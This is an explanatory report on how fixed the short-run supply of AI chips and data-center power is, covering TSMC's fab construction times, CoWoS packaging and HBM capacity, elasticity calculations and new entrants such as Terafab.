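# How fixed the supply of AI chips and data-center power is in the short run

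## What it means for hardware supply to be fixed in the short run

AI models run on specialized chips, which together need more electricity than most sites can deliver. A small number of companies make the chips, while utilities, builders and equipment makers supply the data centers and their power. All of them need months or years to add capacity, however much a buyer offers to pay. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes algorithms as intangible goods that people can easily share, and computing hardware as a tangible product from an extremely concentrated supply chain.

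Suppose researchers find a useful algorithmic idea six months earlier than they otherwise would have. If the hardware it needs can't also arrive six months early, the idea's owners can't make full use of their head start, because they must wait for machines or make do with fewer. Whether the hardware can arrive early depends on how much supply responds, within a given time, to demand that nobody planned for.

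### From wafer to powered building

Companies such as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design AI chips and send the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. According to the research group Epoch AI, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity on the 3- and 5-nanometer processes that AI chips use. In a leading-edge fab, a factory for the newest processes, machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Only ASML builds those machines. Each wafer yields multiple dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

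The die gets a steady supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory beside the die that feed its compute cores. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Another process, advanced packaging, joins the dies to the memory, and most AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS. The resulting package is what people usually mean by an AI chip.

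The package goes onto a board, the board into a server, and the servers into racks with network switches, ordinary processors and cooling equipment. The racks fill a building that needs a large supply of power. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent roughly $53 billion on chip components in 2025, including the boards but not the network switches, ordinary processors, cooling or building, which also take time to put in place. In estimating OpenAI's computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag between when Nvidia sells a chip and when OpenAI can use it.

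### Elasticity of supply

Economists measure the reaction of supply with the price elasticity of supply, which always refers to a stated period:

elasticity of supply = (percentage change in quantity supplied) ÷ (percentage change in price that caused it)

Below 1, supply changes proportionally less than price, and economists call it inelastic. At zero, no price brings forth anything extra.

Suppose the price of AI chips rises by 50% and stays there. Within a year, makers ship 5% more chips than they would have at the old price, so the one-year elasticity of supply is 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. Within three years they ship 60% more, so the three-year elasticity is 1.2. Supply in this example is inelastic over one year but elastic over three. "Fixed in the short run" means the one-year elasticity is close to zero.

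The chip industry has little idle machinery and few finished goods in stock, either of which could let supply rise substantially within a year. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, attributed the company's high profits partly to how fully its fabs were running. Six months later, the chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company checks the progress of AI data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips do not end up in inventory (TSMC, 2026).

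Price is also a poor measure of scarcity in this market. In the same July call, Wei ruled out sudden four- or fivefold price increases, saying customers could not survive them, and described working with customers to allocate wafers among different kinds of processor. Part of the shortage therefore appears as unfilled orders rather than higher prices. An elasticity calculated from TSMC's actual prices would make supply look more responsive than it is, because the price change in the denominator would be too small.

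### Planned growth and the response to a surprise

Fast growth in output can be mistaken for a strong response to price. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chipmaker had long planned to raise output by 50% this year. The price then rises 40% above what everyone expected, and output grows by 53%. If last year's output was 100, the company made 153 instead of the planned 150. That is an increase of 2%, so the elasticity is 2 ÷ 40, or 0.05. Dividing the full 53% by 40 would give 1.3 and make supply look elastic, because it would count growth that was already planned. Elasticity should therefore be measured against planned output. Nobody outside the company can observe the plan directly, so published forecasts are the nearest substitute.

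In January 2026, TSMC forecast revenue growth of close to 30% for the year, based on earlier spending, and announced new investment of $52–56 billion. CEO C.C. Wei said the new investment would contribute "almost none" to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because a new fab takes two to three years to build. It was meant to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. In the near term, TSMC could make smaller gains through measures such as getting more wafers out of existing fabs and converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work.

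By July TSMC had raised the year's investment by about 15% at the midpoint, to $60–64 billion. Investment therefore responded to strong demand within six months, although most of the output it pays for is years away. Output also responded somewhat within the year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) gives a forecast that puts sales about 11% above what the January forecast implied. That is a generous upper estimate of the extra wafers, since revenue also rises with prices and with a shift toward costlier products, and Wei has said that the company's projections tend to be conservative.

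Suppliers' caution further weakens supply's response to demand. A fab is a very large investment that its owner cannot reverse, and orders placed during a shortage are unreliable evidence of demand. Wei said in July that every customer tells the truth, but that all the truths put together are not a truth. TSMC reduces its customers' demand figures before it builds, so some of what buyers would call a surge in demand never becomes a plan for new capacity.

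Electricity has to be planned even further ahead, if TSMC's customers are right. The cloud companies told Wei that they had started work on their power supply five to six years earlier. Power that reaches a data center today may therefore result from a decision made before the current boom, so its arrival doesn't show that a utility can respond quickly to a request made now.

### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

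An idea runs on the installed stock, meaning all the AI chips now in operation, while factories control only how many new chips are made each month. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures each chip's capacity relative to Nvidia's H100 processor. That much hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The count covers chips sold or delivered, so the installed stock was probably somewhat smaller.

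For most long-lived equipment, a year's production is small compared with the stock already in use, so even a large change in output barely changes the total. AI chips are an exception. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which means that, ignoring retirements, two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was added during the year. If deliveries that year had been 5% higher, the year-end stock would have been about 3.3% larger.

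Over shorter periods, the stock of hardware is much harder to change. If it triples every year, it grows by a little under 10% a month, so raising one month's deliveries by 5% enlarges it by less than half a percent. At the same pace, if an idea arrives six months early, the stock is only 58% as large as it would have been had the idea arrived on schedule.

How fixed supply looks also depends on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Part of that growth comes from better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI processors, rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power. Computing power, the unit AI developers care about, can therefore grow even when the supply of wafers is nearly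 fixed. Better designs arrive too slowly to help much with a surprise, though. Wei said in January that a customer needs two or three years to learn to use a new process fully, then another one to two years to bring an approved product to volume production.

### Output follows the scarcest input

A finished package cannot trade missing memory for extra silicon. When inputs cannot replace one another, output equals the smallest amount that any one of them allows:

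chips in operation = minimum of (chips the wafers allow, chips the packaging allows, chips the memory allows, chips the powered buildings allow)

In a hypothetical year with enough wafers for 120,000 chips, packaging for 100,000, memory for 105,000 and powered space for 130,000, the industry gets 100,000 working chips. Packaging is the binding input, meaning the one whose shortage limits the total. Doubling the supply of wafers would not increase output. Raising packaging capacity by 20% would bring only 5% more chips, because memory runs out at 105,000. A price rise can therefore greatly increase the supply of one input while barely changing total output.

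In July 2026, TSMC's Wei said that the company's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed competition from Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology because it would let customers turn more of TSMC's wafers into finished chips. His welcoming a competitor is fairly convincing evidence that the shortage was in packaging.

Inputs also differ in how much of their supply goes to buyers outside the AI industry. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic wafers went into phones and other products, and AI buyers can bid for that capacity. Almost no packaging or HBM capacity is available to them in this way. Epoch AI therefore considers logic less of a constraint than packaging and memory in 2024 and 2025.

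The input that limits supply can change, and informed people disagree about which one it is. In January 2026 the cloud companies told Wei that silicon was the bottleneck and that he should not worry about anything else. They were asking him for more wafers at the time, so they had a reason to play down their other problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) singles out data and energy as bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

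The minimum rule applies most strictly to a chip already in production, because its design fixes how much of each input it needs. Over a few years, designers can change those amounts. Recent designs have made memory scarcer by using more of it, as in Nvidia's B300 and Google's seventh-generation TPU.

### One buyer and the whole industry

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. A single buyer can outrun the industry because it has two sources of extra chips: makers may produce more, or other buyers may go without. For a market in which price decides who gets the chips, the two add up like this:

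elasticity facing one buyer = E ÷ s + D × (1 − s) ÷ s

Here E is the elasticity of the whole industry's supply, s is the buyer's share of purchases, and D is the percentage by which the other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Suppose E is 0.1 and D is 0.5, which are both invented values. A buyer with a tenth of the market then faces a supply elasticity of 5.5, so it can buy more chips with little effect on the price. The elasticity is 0.7 for a buyer with half the market, and only 0.1 for all buyers together, because there are no other buyers to cut their purchases.

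TSMC allocates wafers based on a buyer's contracts and standing with the company as well as its money, which weakens the formula, but the direction still holds. One laboratory's rapid expansion is poor evidence of what the industry could do if every laboratory wanted more chips in the same month, as might happen after someone publishes a good idea.

### What "highly inelastic" leaves open

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described the AI chip supply chain as "highly inelastic and complex". They were writing about governance. Governments can use a supply chain that few companies control, and that nobody can quickly copy, to monitor and restrict AI.

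The claim has little support as a statement about elasticity. Sastry and colleagues base it on high barriers to entry and the difficulty of increasing supply quickly, citing the same source they use for the concentration of cloud services. Their example is the extreme ultraviolet machine, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. This is good evidence that a newcomer would struggle to invent a rival machine, but it doesn't show how many more machines ASML could build next year, which is what matters for short-run supply. They address supply more directly in a footnote elsewhere in the paper, where they explain that new fab capacity takes years to build, so if fabs are already full, lifting a cap on production might yield no additional chips for several years.

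The claim that hardware supply is "highly inelastic" comes with neither a number nor a period. New computing power has since grown 2.5-fold a year, but that neither disproves the claim nor confirms it over three years. Some of the growth was already on the way when the claim was made, and some of the capacity now in use probably began as a response to the 2023 surge in demand. The claim also covers fabs, packaging lines and memory plants together, although each has its own lead time (the wait between an order and usable output), so supply could be highly inelastic for wafers over one year but not for packaging over two.

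## Leading-edge chip factories

TSMC can make more wafers than it planned by getting more out of its existing fabs, which takes months but adds little once they are full, or by building another fab, which adds much more but takes years. It tells investors every quarter when it expects each new fab to start production, so anyone can check how much the extraordinary demand of 2026 moved those dates.

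### Wafers already in production

Machines in a fab lay a thin film on a wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch away part of the film and clean the surface. Repeating these steps for every layer takes months, so most of what a fab delivers in the first quarter after a surprise was already in production when it came.

The evidence on how many months it takes to make the wafers is indirect. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 chip to enter production early in 2026 and output to climb steeply in the second half of the year. That interval presumably includes packaging and testing, so the wafers alone need less time. TSMC's 2-nanometer process followed a similar pattern. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the wafer revenue breakdown in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings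 Call* (2026) lists no 2-nanometer share for the first quarter of 2026. The share was 3% in the second quarter and 8% in the third, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call published by the Wallstreetcn journalist 张.

TSMC's inventory gives another rough estimate of production time. At the end of 2025, the company held inventory equal to 74 days of the cost of the goods it sells. The figure rose to 87 days by the middle of 2026, mainly because of the new 2-nanometer wafers, and fell to 82 once shipments picked up. It overstates the time in production because inventory includes raw silicon and finished goods, although counting half-finished wafers at only part of their final cost has the opposite effect. Together with the 2-nanometer dates, these figures suggest that a wafer on the newest processes spends about three months in the fab, and perhaps longer.

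Suppose a wafer takes four months to process, and TSMC responds to an unexpected rise in demand on January 1 by starting 10% more wafers every day. Output does not change in the first quarter. The extra wafers begin to arrive at the start of May, so output is just under 7% higher in the second quarter and the full 10% higher in the third. Even this slow response assumes that the fab has spare machines.

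### Building a new fab, step by step

Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 chip factories, estimates that a large modern one costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz described a 40,000-square-meter cleanroom with 2,000 production machines, each needing about 50 connections to utilities and process supplies. Construction alone takes 30–40 million hours of work.

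In January 2026, TSMC's four fabs in Arizona were at different stages. The first had been in volume production for about a year, and the second was built but did not yet have its tools. The third was under construction, and TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth. By May, before ground was broken on the fourth fab, customers had claimed all of its output, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

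Building a fab starts with permits and design, followed by the shell and the cleanroom. Blaschitz gives 38 months for a US fab from permitting and design to the first wafers. Arizona's second fab had a finished building by January 2026 and should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, so equipping it and starting it up takes at least 18 to 20 months. Subtracting that from the 38 months leaves up to about a year and a half for permits, design and construction. This estimate is rough because it combines an industry figure with the schedule of a single fab.

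The owner has to order tools while the building is still going up. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are especially hard to get quickly because only ASML makes them. During TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on July 16, an analyst noted that ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its capacity for these machines for 2028. A chipmaker that wants more of them than ASML had planned to build would therefore wait at least about a year and a half, not counting installation. A chipmaker already in ASML's order book waits less, so the wait depends heavily on whether the demand was expected.

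TSMC orders well ahead for this reason. In July, Huang, its chief financial officer, foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. By October, he described equipment supply as tight, according to the transcript 张 published.

Once the tools arrive, engineers connect them and run trial wafers, adjusting the process until enough of the dies work. This step is called qualification. Customers also have to approve their own chips before buying in quantity. The fab then starts selling wafers, at first with a fraction of its eventual capacity. Wei told investors in April that the ramp to full volume takes one to two years, on top of two to three years to build the fab. The 2-nanometer process is in the middle of its ramp. A year after volume production began, TSMC expected annual capacity for the process to more than double in 2027.

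### Why published construction times differ

Published figures for how long it takes to build a fab range from under two years to seven, mostly because they use different starting and finishing points. Three of the figures, including CNAS's, come from outside the industry. The economic model *GATE* (2025), which simulates the effects of AI automation, uses VerWey's 2021 sample of 635 fab projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years.

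| Source | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| VerWey, cited in *GATE* | 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on region | Start of construction to production, for fabs built between 1990 and 2020 |
| Exyte, in Semiconductor Digest | 38 months in the US, 34 in Europe | For the US, permitting and design to the first wafers; the European figure appears to cover the same |
| Exyte, in Semiconductor Digest | About 20 months in Taiwan | One very large fab |
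| CNAS | 2 to 4 years, sometimes longer | Constructing an additional fab |
| TSMC | 2 to 3 years, then 1 to 2 more | Building the fab, then raising it to volume |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3 to 5 years | Building a fab |
| TSMC | 5 to 7 years | Developing a new process, building the capacity and raising it to volume |

TSMC's two stages total three to five years, the same range as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which probably includes the ramp in its building time. Exyte's US figure is a little longer than TSMC's two to three years, partly because it includes permitting and design and partly because TSMC builds mostly in Taiwan. VerWey measures from the start of construction. The sample goes back to 1990, so it includes many fabs smaller and simpler than any TSMC is building for AI chips.

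Location makes the largest difference to how quickly a fab is built. Blaschitz attributes Taiwan's speed to its suppliers and its builders' experience. Builders there put up fabs so regularly that they can work from drawings with half the usual detail. Foreign owners can benefit too, since an American company owned the 20-month fab in Blaschitz's example. Even a determined buyer can't easily move that experience to Arizona or Texas, though TSMC says it has become faster and more confident in its own work in Arizona.

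*GATE*, which models AI progress, assumes that companies need about two years to expand computing hardware at normal cost, with a range of one to four, and must pay a steep premium to go faster. Two years is reasonable for a new fab in Taiwan to produce its first wafers. By TSMC's account, it is too short for the fab to reach full output, and it is much too short if the fab also needs a new manufacturing process.

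### Old investment, present output

Because of these lead times, TSMC expects its 2026 investment to contribute mainly to production in 2028 and 2029, and the wafers available in 2026 depend on what it spent several years earlier. CNAS finds that TSMC invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had started the AI boom in late 2022. Chiam and colleagues find that investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. TSMC spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and much of the 2025 spending has not yet led to any wafer production.

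Spending more does not bring proportionally more wafers either. Huang said in January that the same monthly capacity costs substantially more on the 2-nanometer process than on the 3-nanometer one, and will cost more again on the next process, A14. When TSMC raised its 2026 budget in July, Wei named rising demand as the main reason and higher tool prices as the second. Some of the increase therefore paid for the same tools at a higher price, so the jump in investment overstates the increase in supply.

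### Why cleanroom space is the limit

According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC can't start more 3-nanometer wafers because it has nowhere to put the machines. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the tools have to stand in a cleanroom, which CNAS describes as cleaner than a hospital operating theater. The fab that Exyte described has 2,000 tools and an average of 20 square meters per tool, including aisles and handling equipment. If a chipmaker's cleanrooms are full, getting a lithography machine early doesn't help it make more chips.

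An owner could shorten the wait for wafers by putting up buildings before it needs them and buying the tools only when demand appears. The building makes up less than a third of a fab's cost. Judging by Arizona, having an empty building ready in the US would cut the wait from about 38 months to about 20. When an analyst asked Wei in April whether TSMC would build cleanroom space first, Wei replied only that the company was speeding up both construction and tool purchases. Several billion dollars is still a lot to spend on a building that may stand empty, and TSMC had just come through two years of restrained investment.

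In April, TSMC also planned to wind down two old fabs that process smaller wafers (6 and 8 inches) and use the space to support leading-edge production. It did not say how many wafers this would add. Converting an old fab for the newest processes is a large construction job, so the space may suit supporting work better than a full production line.

Lithography machines could replace cleanrooms as the next constraint. In October TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction, and it planned 13 in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next few years, counting packaging plants. If those buildings are ready in 2027 and 2028, they will all need tools at about the same time. Huang's comment about tight equipment supply and ASML's decision to expand for 2028 both suggest such a shift.

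### What existing fabs can add sooner

The largest quick gain in output in recent years came from using idle machines. CNAS reports that TSMC used only about 70% of its 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025 and close to 100%, or slightly more, from late that year. Going from 70% to 100% raises output by 43% without new tools. Supply on this process was therefore quite elastic within a year, because demand surged while TSMC had spare capacity. TSMC cannot repeat this gain until demand falls or new capacity opens.

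A fab can run above 100% of its rated capacity because the rating allows for maintenance and other pauses. TSMC has delayed some maintenance to keep its machines running, according to CNAS, and Chiam and colleagues expected its 3-nanometer lines to run above their rating in the second half of 2026. Running above the rating adds at most a few percent to output, and some of that gain will be lost later, when the machines get the delayed maintenance.

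Converting tools from the 5-nanometer process to the 3-nanometer one provides more 3-nanometer capacity, though TSMC has not said how much. The two processes share much of their equipment, and the tools are already installed in a working cleanroom. But each converted tool reduces 5-nanometer output, which AI companies also want. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a variant of the 5-nanometer process, while their successor, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometer one. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. Much of the conversion therefore replaces older AI chips with newer ones, so total computing power rises by less than the new chips provide.

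TSMC also moves individual steps to other fabs. If a 3-nanometer line is short of one type of machine, a fab built for the 7-nanometer process may be able to handle some of the less demanding layers, freeing the scarce machine for the layers that only it can print. The gain depends on which machines are short and which sit idle elsewhere, and neither TSMC nor Chiam and colleagues quantified it. Ordinary productivity improvements are small by comparison. Wei said that using AI in TSMC's own fabs brought a gain of 1% or 2%, at no cost to the company.

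TSMC's revenue sets an upper limit on the combined effect of these measures. If wafer sales grew in line with total revenue, the shares that TSMC reports for each process imply that 3-nanometer revenue rose by about 63% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and 5-nanometer revenue by about 11%. Their combined revenue, which largely excludes the effect of converting tools from one process to the other, rose by 34%. None of the new 3-nanometer fabs had opened by then.

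Much of that 34% would have happened without surprise demand. On the July call, an analyst cited a TSMC chart as showing combined 3- and 5-nanometer capacity growing about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, or 18% over three quarters. The remaining increase of about 14% includes price increases and the shift toward more expensive 3-nanometer wafers, as well as any unplanned output. The five-year average is also a poor guide to what TSMC had planned for 2026. Still, it looks unlikely that surprise demand raised the number of wafers by more than 10% within nine months, and the true figure may be well below that.

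### How far money moved the schedules

TSMC's second Arizona fab suggests that urgency can do little to speed up a project in its late stages. In January 2026 the building was finished and customers were pressing for wafers, and TSMC brought the start of volume production forward to the second half of 2027. Nine months later, after raising its investment for the year, it narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2027 and described this as slightly earlier than planned. Because the third quarter was already within the earlier range, the change was at most six months and probably closer to two or three. Even with a finished building, strong demand and ample money, TSMC still needed more than a year and a half to start volume production.

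Opening a fab early also helps wafer buyers less at first than the earlier date suggests, because a new fab increases its output gradually. Suppose output rises steadily from zero to full capacity over 18 months, and the fab opens three months early. By the original opening date, it will have produced only about a week's worth of full output. The gain then grows, reaching three months' worth of full output by the time the fab would originally have reached full capacity.

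TSMC seems to be adding fabs faster in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. It does not usually add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but in April 2026 it announced a new 3-nanometer fab there, with volume production due in the first half of 2027, nine to fourteen months later. In October it kept that date and announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028, fifteen to twenty months away.

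Neither schedule fits Wei's two to three years for a fab built from scratch. The most likely explanation for the first is that a building, perhaps intended for another process, was already well under way when TSMC made the announcement. The second could just about be a new project, since the later end of its schedule matches the 20 months that Exyte gives for Taiwan, but a prepared site would make it easier. TSMC did something similar in Japan, where its second fab was already under construction in January without a settled process. By April, TSMC had chosen the 3-nanometer process, with production planned for 2028.

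A chipmaker with several buildings in progress can thus respond to unexpected demand within about a year by changing what it installs in them. Some of the extra 3-nanometer wafers, however, displace whatever else the building would have made. Expanding total capacity takes longer. *GATE* assumes that a high enough premium buys faster expansion, which is a weakness at least for leading-edge fabs. In 2026, extra spending changed the use of buildings quickly but brought a finished one into production only a few months sooner.

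### Terafab and the new entrants

Other companies have noticed that TSMC can't keep up. In early 2026 Elon Musk, whose companies include Tesla and xAI, announced a plan called Terafab to make chips in his own fabs. When an analyst asked Wei about it in April, Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts" and that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. On that schedule, a project begun in spring 2026 would produce its first wafers in 2028 or 2029 and reach volume between 2029 and 2031. Exyte's figure of 38 months for a US fab would put the first wafers in mid-2029.

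Wei was talking about a possible competitor, so he had an incentive to make its task sound hard. But TSMC's own projects in the US have not gone much faster, even though it has more experience than anyone. A newcomer also lacks a working manufacturing process. Unless it can license one, TSMC's five to seven years for A14, which include developing the technology, are probably a better comparison.

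Samsung and Intel already have leading-edge fabs, so they don't have to wait for one to be built. Samsung has won some of Tesla's chips, including the AI5 and AI6, although Chiam and colleagues note that Tesla is also having them made at TSMC. A designer that switches manufacturers still has to adapt its chip to the new manufacturer's process. Wei said on the July call that choosing a process, testing it, preparing the capacity and ramping up takes about five years. That estimate, too, comes from a seller with an interest in keeping its customers. A customer that designed its chip for two suppliers from the start could switch much sooner.

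By October, TSMC was in talks with Terafab about using the project's capacity, according to Wei, who said any arrangement was possible as long as TSMC operated the fab. TSMC had also sent a team to look at sites in Texas. An agreement would give Terafab a proven process and TSMC another cleanroom without having to pay for it alone. The fab would take as long to build as any other in the US, and its lithography machines would have to come from ASML.

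## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A leading-edge fab makes only the processor of an AI chip. A packaging company, usually TSMC itself, then joins the processor to memory supplied by a memory maker. Packaging capacity has grown far faster than fab capacity since 2022, and TSMC can add more in about a year if it already has a building. Memory is made in separate fabs, which also take years to build.

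### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate, which is also the order of assembly. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for the original version, CoWoS-S.

TSMC makes interposers on blank silicon wafers. An interposer is a thin sheet of wiring that lies under the processor and its memory. Machines etch deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals between the chips above and the circuit board below. Machines then add several layers of horizontal copper wiring and tiny copper pillars tipped with solder. An interposer has no transistors, so making one resembles only the wiring stage of making a processor.

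Next, machines place processor dies and memory stacks on the pillars, and an oven melts the solder to fix them in place. The dies and stacks have already passed separate tests, because one faulty part would waste every good part beside it. Resin fills the gaps under the dies and then covers the dies. TSMC turns the wafer over and grinds the back until the interposer is about a tenth of a millimeter thick, which exposes the lower ends of the copper wires.

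The back of the wafer then gets solder bumps, and a saw cuts the wafer into pieces, each with one set of chips on top. Each piece goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the closely packed connections out to the wider spacing of an ordinary circuit board. Finally, the maker tests the finished package. A failure at this point is expensive because the maker can hardly recover the processor and memory inside.

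In an ordinary package, the processor sits directly on a substrate and reaches its memory through the circuit board, where the wires are too coarse for HBM. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines, so a chip with eight stacks has more than 16,000, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. As Epoch AI explains, conventional packaging cannot provide such dense connections. A designer could use ordinary memory instead, but the result would be a different chip that is much slower for most AI work.

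TSMC also offers two newer versions, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L, for larger packages. TSMC's *CoWoS* gives the maximum interposer size for CoWoS-S as about 2,700 square millimeters, or 3.3 times the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with layers of polymer and copper. CoWoS-L does much the same but adds small pieces of silicon where the wiring must be densest, and it has been in volume production since 2024. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (December 2025) reported that TSMC's expansion centered on CoWoS-L, while the company was reallocating equipment to add CoWoS-S capacity.

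### Estimated capacity from 2023 to 2028

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers. The figures in circulation are estimates from analysts, investors and equipment suppliers. News outlets copy them from one another, so several similar numbers may have a single origin.

Estimates that TrendForce reported in December 2025 put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 75,000–80,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives 120,000–140,000 for 2026. The 2027 figure in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) is market talk. The only figure for 2028 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which retells a Taiwanese news report.

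Growth rates give a rough estimate of capacity in earlier years. In August 2026 He Jun, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said that CoWoS capacity had doubled three years in a row, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026). If he meant 2023 to 2025, capacity was just under 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and just under 20,000 at the end of 2023. If he meant 2024 to 2026, both figures are somewhat lower.

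| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 15,000–20,000 | Worked backward from later estimates |
| End of 2024 | 30,000–40,000 | Worked backward from later estimates |
| End of 2025 | 75,000–80,000 | Industry estimates, from TrendForce |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Forecast, from TrendForce |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk, from Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Reported plan, from AsiaAI.FYI |

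These numbers fit TSMC's May 2026 forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or at least nineteenfold in total. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, that growth rate implies it was at most about 10,600 in 2022. By comparison, TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometer capacity only triples over the same period.

However, TSMC had already planned much of this growth, and the estimates for 2026 barely changed when demand exceeded expectations. In December 2025, the forecast for CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 was 120,000–130,000 wafers a month. By September, TSMC had raised its sales forecast considerably, but the CoWoS estimate was 130,000, only 4% above the middle of the December range. These rough estimates suggest, but don't prove, that even packaging capacity responds weakly to unexpected demand within a year.

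### Why packaging expands faster than fabs

Packaging needs far less investment than leading-edge wafers. In July 2026 TSMC planned to spend 70–80% of the year's budget, or at least $42 billion, on advanced manufacturing processes, and 10–20%, or $6–13 billion, on advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits of a processor, so TSMC can print it without extreme ultraviolet machines and doesn't have to wait for ASML.

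TSMC can also add packaging capacity by converting existing buildings. In 2024 it bought a former display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux and turned it into a packaging plant, AP8. A display factory already has large cleanrooms, and packaging is less sensitive to dust than printing 3-nanometer circuits. TrendForce reported that equipment began moving into AP8 in the last quarter of 2025, a little over a year after the purchase, and into AP7, a plant in Chiayi, in the same quarter.

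Once a building is ready, the wait for tools determines how quickly capacity can be added. In July 2026, Chen gave lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment. Three months later, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put them at eight months. Assuming that installing and qualifying the tools takes another three or four months, new capacity arrives roughly a year after the order. Arizona's second fab, which also had a finished building, needs at least 18 to 20 months.

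In July 2026, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them, and Chen reports fears that this would delay deliveries. At the lead times Chen gives, a tool ordered in August 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest. Most of what TSMC can package in early 2027 therefore depends on equipment it ordered by the summer of 2026.

A higher price for packaging would probably not shorten the queue much. Tom's Hardware described reports, unconfirmed by TSMC, that the company might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%. By Epoch AI's estimate, packaging made up about 15% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, so a 20% increase would raise that cost by only 3%. Hardly any buyer would give up an AI chip over that. TSMC would earn more revenue, but its expansion isn't delayed by a lack of money.

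### Overflow to ASE, Amkor and Intel

Companies that specialize in packaging and testing, such as ASE and Amkor, handle part of the demand that TSMC cannot meet. According to the June 2026 estimates, their new capacity would add another 50,000–60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000 and their share to more than a quarter. Equipment suppliers had earlier expected ASE alone to more than triple its capacity to 20,000–25,000 wafers a month.

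Packaging firms' capacity isn't a full substitute for TSMC's. Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that ASE and Amkor could not make silicon interposers and had to get them from a foundry, a contract chipmaker such as UMC. TSMC was outsourcing mainly products with simpler wiring, according to TrendForce's December report. TrendForce also described packaging firms moving into the harder step of placing chips on the interposer wafer, so the difference may shrink.

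Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges, embedded in the substrate where two dies need a dense connection. These take much less silicon than a full interposer, which lies under the whole package. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google, and Amazon as potential customers, for Nvidia's future Feynman processor, a future Google TPU, and Amazon's Trainium3. These are press reports rather than announced orders. In July an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would help if a customer ran into trouble with Intel's technology. Wei replied that TSMC would do whatever it could for the customer's business.

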